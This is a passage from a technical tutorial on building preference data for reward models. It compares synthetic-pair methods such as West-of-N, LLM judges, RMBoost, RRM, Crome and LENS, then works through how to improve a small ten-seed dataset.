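The scoring model with the highest original accuracy also lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewordings. Both models in the table were trained on far more varied data than ten seeds can provide, so a model trained on the running example will probably be at least as sensitive to rewording. However, nobody has reported this test on such a small dataset.

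An author can test for a preference for length by writing pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better, such as answers to a question that asks for a one-word reply. A model that learned the intended quality should rank most of these pairs correctly. One that learned only to prefer longer answers should get nearly all of them wrong, and one that learned nothing should get about half right. Ten such pairs can reveal a strong shortcut, because a model that guesses gets two or fewer right only 5.5% of the time. Detecting smaller effects takes many more pairs.

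Accuracy also misses arbitrary preferences between equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", for which both "red" and "green" are correct. A model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Ten pairs that each have one clear winner cannot reveal arbitrary preferences because they include no ties.

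All these tests need independent pairs. Fifty rewordings of one question about eggs test stability on that question, but their effective sample size for new questions is one. Even with 50 independent pairs, a score of 80% has a range of 66% to 90%, according to the interval table. A test set of that size would contain five times as many independent judgments as the 1,000-row file.

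## Ways of making more pairs that do add information

Synthetic pairs can improve a reward model, and large projects now rely on them. Processing ten seed pairs cannot reveal preferences that the seeds don't contain, but a method can add information from other sources, such as new answers, labels from a judge that has learned from other people's preferences, or an assumption about which differences don't matter. Each source also introduces errors, which the reward model learns.

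### New answers with new judgments

The most direct method is to sample two answers to a prompt from a language model and have a judge pick the better one. If the judge is a preference model trained on the existing comparisons, this is a form of self-training. The judge then labels every pair, including pairs it can hardly tell apart, and it will label many of those wrongly.

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, reduced this problem by sampling many answers and keeping only the two extremes. Their procedure has five steps:

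1. Train a base preference model on the existing pairs.
2. For each new prompt, sample N answers from the policy.
3. Let the base model rank them, and mark the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
4. Optionally, discard pairs about which the base model is unsure, or whose answers the policy would rarely write.
5. Train the final reward model on equal numbers of old and new pairs.

They prove that the labels are usually right if the base model is good. If the probability it gives every pair is within ε of the true one, then for very large N the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The bound subtracts ε twice because the base model may overrate the pair it selects and underrate the pair with the clearest true difference. The guaranteed probability is 90% when ε = 0.05, but only 50%, the same as random guessing, when ε = 0.25.

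In their main experiment, the researchers trained the base model on half of a dataset of 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They made the new pairs using prompts from the other half, with N = 64. To measure the effect on a policy, they used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, then used a separate rater model to compare that answer with an ordinary one.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out human pairs | Win rate of the selected answers |
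|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus ordinary self-training (N = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best answer against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus West-of-N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Ordinary self-training slightly lowered accuracy, while West-of-N helped about as much as, or more than, adding human labels for the other half of the data. Pace and colleagues think this is partly because the new answers come from the policy itself. The human comparisons were between answers the policy would rarely write, so they were less useful for scoring its output. The gains were smaller when the base model was less accurate.

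A base model trained on ten seeds would be a poor starting point. If it has learned mainly that longer answers are better, it will mark the longest of 64 answers as chosen and the shortest as rejected. The new pairs would then support that shortcut more strongly than the seeds did.

#### Language models as judges

Current projects usually take their labels from a general-purpose language model instead. *RankJudge* (2026) calls pairwise judging by models "the dominant scalable substitute for human preference collection". In Constitutional AI, an early example, a model compared two answers using a written list of principles, and its judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness.

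Such a judge needs no seeds, because its standard for a good answer comes from its own training. Its labels are therefore informative, but they reflect the preferences of its developers and their labelers, who may want something different than the author of the ten pairs does. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) lists known biases toward long answers, answers in a particular position and answers from the judge's own model family. It also compares language models' predictions of what users will find engaging to what users of online platforms did engage with. The two don't always match, and the models may put too much weight on explicit logical presentation.

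Judges can fail badly on unusual material. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites evidence that their verdicts on harmfulness can be close to chance in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful answers. A judge that works well on questions about eggs may therefore be useless for a safety dataset.

Developers try to limit these errors with several checks. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes how its makers built pairs for a benchmark on AI agents:

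- Three judge models score each candidate from 1 to 5, and the program takes the median.
- None of the judges is a model that wrote the candidates.
- The pairs include both near misses, with a gap of 1 point, and clear cases.
- Another judging pass compares the two candidates directly, and the program drops the pair if the verdicts conflict.
- Two people independently judge a sample.

Cohen's κ for the two people's agreement was between 0.71 and 0.86, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each candidate is equally likely to win, they agreed on about 86% to 93% of pairs. People can therefore judge the pairs consistently, but an audit of the labels also needs to measure how often the people agree with the judges.

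Published datasets show why such checks are worthwhile. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Not every disagreement is a labeling error, since people disagree with one another and the reward model makes mistakes. But selecting pairs by this score, task type and ratings of prompt quality produced a dataset 30% smaller than the best of the five, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

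### Answers written to fit a label

A program can also choose the label first and then have a language model write an answer that fits it. RLCD, mentioned earlier, does this by giving the model opposite instructions for the two answers. In *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the language model first answers the prompt normally. The program then chooses whether the second answer should be better or worse, and the model writes it by revising the first, following a list of aspects such as relevance, completeness and accuracy.

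For the egg question, the program could give the model the answer that says "for six minutes" and ask it to make the answer less precise. The model might replace "for six minutes" with "for a while". The label is probably right because making an answer worse in a stated way is easier than judging which of two independent answers is better. If the program asks for "better" and "worse" rewrites equally often, knowing that an answer is a rewrite doesn't reveal its label.

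The researchers compared four ways of making synthetic pairs on QA Feedback, a dataset of long answers to factual questions. The dataset has 14,982 human-judged training pairs. A small PaLM 2 model trained on those pairs alone reached 70.3% accuracy.

| Source of synthetic pairs | Synthetic pairs only | Human and synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels two sampled answers | 57.8% | 64.1% |
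| West-of-N | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| RLCD | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| RMBoost | 64.1% | 75.0% |

On this dataset, data from two of the four methods made the reward model worse when mixed with human data, and data from another made no difference. No synthetic dataset matched the human pairs on its own. Results on the other datasets were mostly better, and RMBoost usually gave the largest gain.

The size of the gain is uncertain, though. Nearly all the accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the researchers used only 256 test pairs to measure each one. If so, the improvement from 70.3% to 75.0% amounts to 12 more correct pairs, and each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

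Much of the benefit seems to come from the list of aspects. In a test with another model, Shen and colleagues replaced the list with general words such as "good" and "bad", and accuracy fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with human data alone. They acknowledge that the method assumes whoever writes the list knows all the criteria that matter. If the list leaves out honesty, for example, no rewrites will be designed to vary honesty. Including completeness will tend to make the better answers longer, and the chosen answers in their data did tend to be longer than the rejected ones.

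A variant keeps an existing good answer as the chosen one and has the model write only a worse version. It did better than the standard method on two of three datasets, and an author with ten good answers could use it immediately. But every rewrite is a rejected answer, so the reward model can learn to recognize the rewriting model's style instead of the fault introduced in the rewrite.

### Teaching the reward model what doesn't matter

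Some methods add pairs in which a shortcut feature fails to predict the label, without adding any opinion about which of two answers to a question is better.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, did this by combining answers from different prompts. RRM stands for robust reward model. The program labels each new combination by a fixed rule:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stays.
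- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie.

The second rule can counteract the "it is" shortcut from the egg and France pairs. It adds a row for the egg question in which "Boil it until it is done." wins against "The capital is Paris." The winning answer contains "it is", which contradicts the shortcut.

To see how strongly such rows counteract a shortcut, suppose every chosen answer in the dataset has some feature that no rejected answer has. Take one prompt with its own two answers and four borrowed from two other pairs. These six answers give 15 possible comparisons.

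| Comparison | Number | Feature on the winning side | Feature on the losing side | Tie, feature on one side | No difference in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own two answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own answer against a borrowed one | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Two borrowed answers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A tie counts as half a win for each side, so the feature has five wins and four losses. A model whose only input is this feature would learn a weight of ln(5/4), or about 0.22, and give the answer with the feature a 56% chance of winning. Training it on the original pairs alone could push that probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

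The researchers tested the method on about 700,000 preference pairs. Each original pair produced 14 new ones, but most were too easy to be useful. So they scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. The final dataset had 2.4 million rows. The model was Gemma-2-9b-it, which takes both answers as input together.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM |
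|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat, hard pairs | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The method helped most on the hard chat pairs but reduced accuracy on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect that style affects mathematics and code less. Policies trained with DPO on the robust model's labels wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers. The ordinary reward model learned to favor that phrase, and the robust one was less affected. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers across prompts is effective.

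The rule can combine the 20 answers from ten seeds into 1,900 distinct rows, almost twice as many as in the running example. Only ten of these rows compare two answers to the same question, so the file still contains ten judgments about quality. Another 360 teach only that an answer should fit its question, and the remaining 1,530 are ties.

The rule can mislabel answers too. "It is the city where the government sits." fits Italy as well as France, so the program would be wrong to mark it as irrelevant after borrowing it for the question about Italy. The rule also assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, which is plausible when a language model wrote the answer but less so when an author made it absurd on purpose.

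#### Changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines similar ties with targeted rewriting. In its method, Crome, a language model first lists the qualities that should decide whether an answer is good, such as factual accuracy or clarity. The model then rewrites an existing answer to improve or damage one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen answer.

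Even a careful rewrite changes other things. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the reward model could still learn to reward length from these pairs. Crome places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, without trying to edit length or other surface features directly. As with copies that have opposite labels, the loss on a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal. The clearer, longer answer about eggs should get no extra credit when the question is about South Africa's president, so the reward model learns to reward clarity only when the answer fits the question.

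The researchers trained their models on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash doing the rewriting. They kept the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. These are the results for Bradley-Terry reward models with 9 billion parameters:

| Training | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
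| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome gained more than 8 points over ordinary training on the altered pairs of reWordBench, but accuracy on pairs from the original dataset fell slightly. Shortcuts that hold in the training data also help on held-out data from the same source, so an author who tested only on such data would conclude that the method doesn't work.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie. This worked better than rewriting without any ties, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Ties between answers placed under unrelated questions gave the best overall result on RewardBench.

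With Crome, the reward model learns the rewriting model's standard of quality. If the rewriter makes answers more cautious when asked to improve them, the reward model will learn to reward caution. The rewriter's ability also matters. For a reward model that reads both answers together, accuracy on reWordBench was 72.7% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter and 67.9% with a smaller open model, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. The method needs several model calls for each original pair, which is a lot of computation for a large dataset but very little for ten seeds.

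### Small changes in the model's internal representation

Rewording a text can change its meaning in ways that are hard to notice. Tao, Du and Li's *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) introduces LENS, which makes new pairs from the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each answer, instead of writing new text.

For every answer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces a list of 4,096 numbers. A small network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress this list to 16 numbers and to reconstruct the original from them. During training, an extra loss term pushes the compressed versions of chosen and rejected answers apart. The program then adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible results and expands them back to 4,096. It gives each new list the same label as its original, and another small network learns to score the new lists.

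The method assumes that moving a short distance in this compressed space rarely changes which answer people prefer. Under that assumption, Tao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the score gap can shrink. Let e⁺ and e⁻ be the original representations of the chosen and rejected answers, ê⁺ and ê⁻ the synthetic ones, and r the best possible reward function. With high probability,

r(ê⁺) − r(ê⁻) ≥ r(e⁺) − r(e⁻) − 2L · (G · t + ε)^α

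Here t bounds the size of the noise, ε is the autoencoder's largest error in reconstructing a representation, and G limits how much noise can change the reconstruction. L and α limit how quickly the reward can change between nearby representations. A pair is certain to keep its order only if the original gap is larger than the amount subtracted. In a test with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, 93.9% of the synthetic pairs kept their order, and the average gap fell from 2.86 to 2.64.

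A second theorem is meant to show that the synthetic pairs improve the reward model if there are enough originals, and the paper estimates that 66 are enough. But the last step of the proof wrongly reverses an inequality. With that corrected, the paper's estimates give the condition N^0.24 < 2.73, which holds only for fewer than 66 original pairs. The theorem also compares upper limits on two errors, which doesn't prove that one error is smaller. The case for LENS therefore depends on the experiments.

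The researchers expanded 1,000 human-judged pairs from HH-RLHF up to eightfold. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and a stronger reward model from Skywork scored the picks (higher is better).

| Method | Original 1,000 pairs | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| New text, small scoring network | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
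| Noise added directly to the 4,096 numbers | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |

The text methods in this comparison sampled new answers and labeled them with a reward model trained on more than 100,000 pairs. They did worse than LENS despite having far more preference information. LENS also took only 0.2 hours to generate its data, compared with 3.6 hours for the text methods. Adding noise without the autoencoder hardly helped, so the compression seems to matter.

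However, no person judged the selected answers, and the Skywork model has its own biases. GPT-4 preferred a policy trained on answers selected by LENS's reward model over one based on new text, by 61% to 39%, but this was also a model's judgment.

The smallest experiment used 100 original pairs. Expanding them fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, still far below the 1.43 that 1,000 real pairs achieved without synthetic ones. With ten pairs, the autoencoder would have only 20 answers to learn from. Its extra loss term would separate chosen from rejected answers by whatever distinguishes them, including the phrase "it is". The noise is too small to remove such a feature, because each synthetic answer is meant to stay close to its original. The assumption about short distances can also fail in text, as with cooking an egg for six minutes or sixty.

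### Combining human and synthetic labels

A project with both kinds of labels has to decide how much to trust each. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a separate weight for every row. They trained a reward model with all weights equal, measured its loss on a small, carefully made target dataset, and calculated how a slight change in each row's weight would have changed that loss. They then adjusted the weights and repeated the process.

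The main dataset had 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, and Gemini 3 Flash labeled the same pairs again. Reward models trained on a mix of human and synthetic labels with learned weights did better than those trained on human labels alone or on the same mix with equal weights. This is good evidence that a judge's labels can add to human ones if training can discount the bad ones.

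With this method, the target dataset determines what counts as good, since the weights favor whatever improves results on it. Driss and colleagues used 3,000 expert comparisons for one target and 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding for another. Someone with ten hand-written pairs has far less data, and weights fitted to those ten would mostly reflect their accidental features.

### Repairing the running example

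An author with one working day can turn the ten seeds into a much better dataset without any of the more elaborate methods.

The first step is to write 40 more seeds, which takes about four hours at the same speed as the first ten. They should cover different kinds of tasks, such as explanations, calculations, advice and short factual questions, rather than four versions of the question about capitals. Ideally, a second person writes some of them, because otherwise one author's habits will appear in all 50. Ten of the 50 go into a test set before anything else happens, and the other 40 are for training.

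Next, the author matches length and tone within each pair. The egg pair's rejected answer has 6 words and the chosen one has 16. A better rejected answer would be "Lower it into boiling water, leave it until it's done, then cool it under cold water," which also has 16 words but omits the cooking time. With DPO, answers this similar may increase the risk that the chosen answer becomes less likely, so the author should track its probability during training. Where matching would sound unnatural, the longer answer should be the better one in about half of the pairs. In 40 pairs, it is consistent with chance for the longer answer to be better in 14 to 26 of them.

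The remaining steps add new answers and new judgments:

```
rows = copy(train_seeds)                       # 40 pairs
new_rows = []
for seed in train_seeds:
    for prompt in write_new_prompts(seed, 4):
        for (a, b) in sample_two_pairs(prompt):
            winner_1 = judge(prompt, a, b)
            winner_2 = judge(prompt, b, a)     # order swapped
            if winner_1 == winner_2:
                new_rows.append(make_row(seed, prompt, a, b, winner_1))
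audit(random_sample(new_rows, 100))            # by a person
rows = rows + new_rows
for row in rows:
    row.weight = 1 / rows_from_same_seed(row)
```

A language model writes four related prompts for each of the 40 seeds, and the author deletes any that make no sense. The policy then writes four answers to each prompt, which form two separate pairs, for up to 320 new pairs. A judge, preferably a model from a different family than the policy, compares each pair in both orders, which takes up to 640 calls. If its choice changes with the order for a quarter of the 320 pairs, dropping those leaves 240, and adding the seeds makes a training set of 280 rows.

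A person then judges 100 of the new pairs without seeing the judge's labels, which takes about 50 minutes at half a minute each. If the two agree on 80, the true agreement rate is probably between 71% and 87%, or in a somewhat wider range because several pairs come from the same seed. This would be about as good as the agreement between InstructGPT's labelers. The author then looks for a pattern in the 20 disagreements. If the judge picked the longer answer in 17 of them, it probably favors length, and the author should change its instructions and run it again. The person's verdict replaces the judge's in all 100 rows.

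The weights give every seed's group the same total influence, even if the judge's inconsistencies removed most of its rows. But in a group of nine rows, the hand-written pair gets only a ninth of the weight. An author who trusts the seeds more than the judge can give each seed half of its group's weight and divide the rest among the other rows.

The result has 280 rows instead of 1,000, but they contain more information. With seven rows per seed and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 280 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 70, compared with 10 for the original file. The correlation is a guess, and 70 is probably too high because the formula ignores errors that the judge makes on all subjects.

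Finally, the author records the seed and the source of the label for every row, and puts a description at the top of the file:

> This demonstration dataset contains 50 seed pairs written by one author, 10 of them reserved for testing. It also contains another 240 training pairs with sampled answers, labeled by a language model. A person checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 80 before any were corrected.
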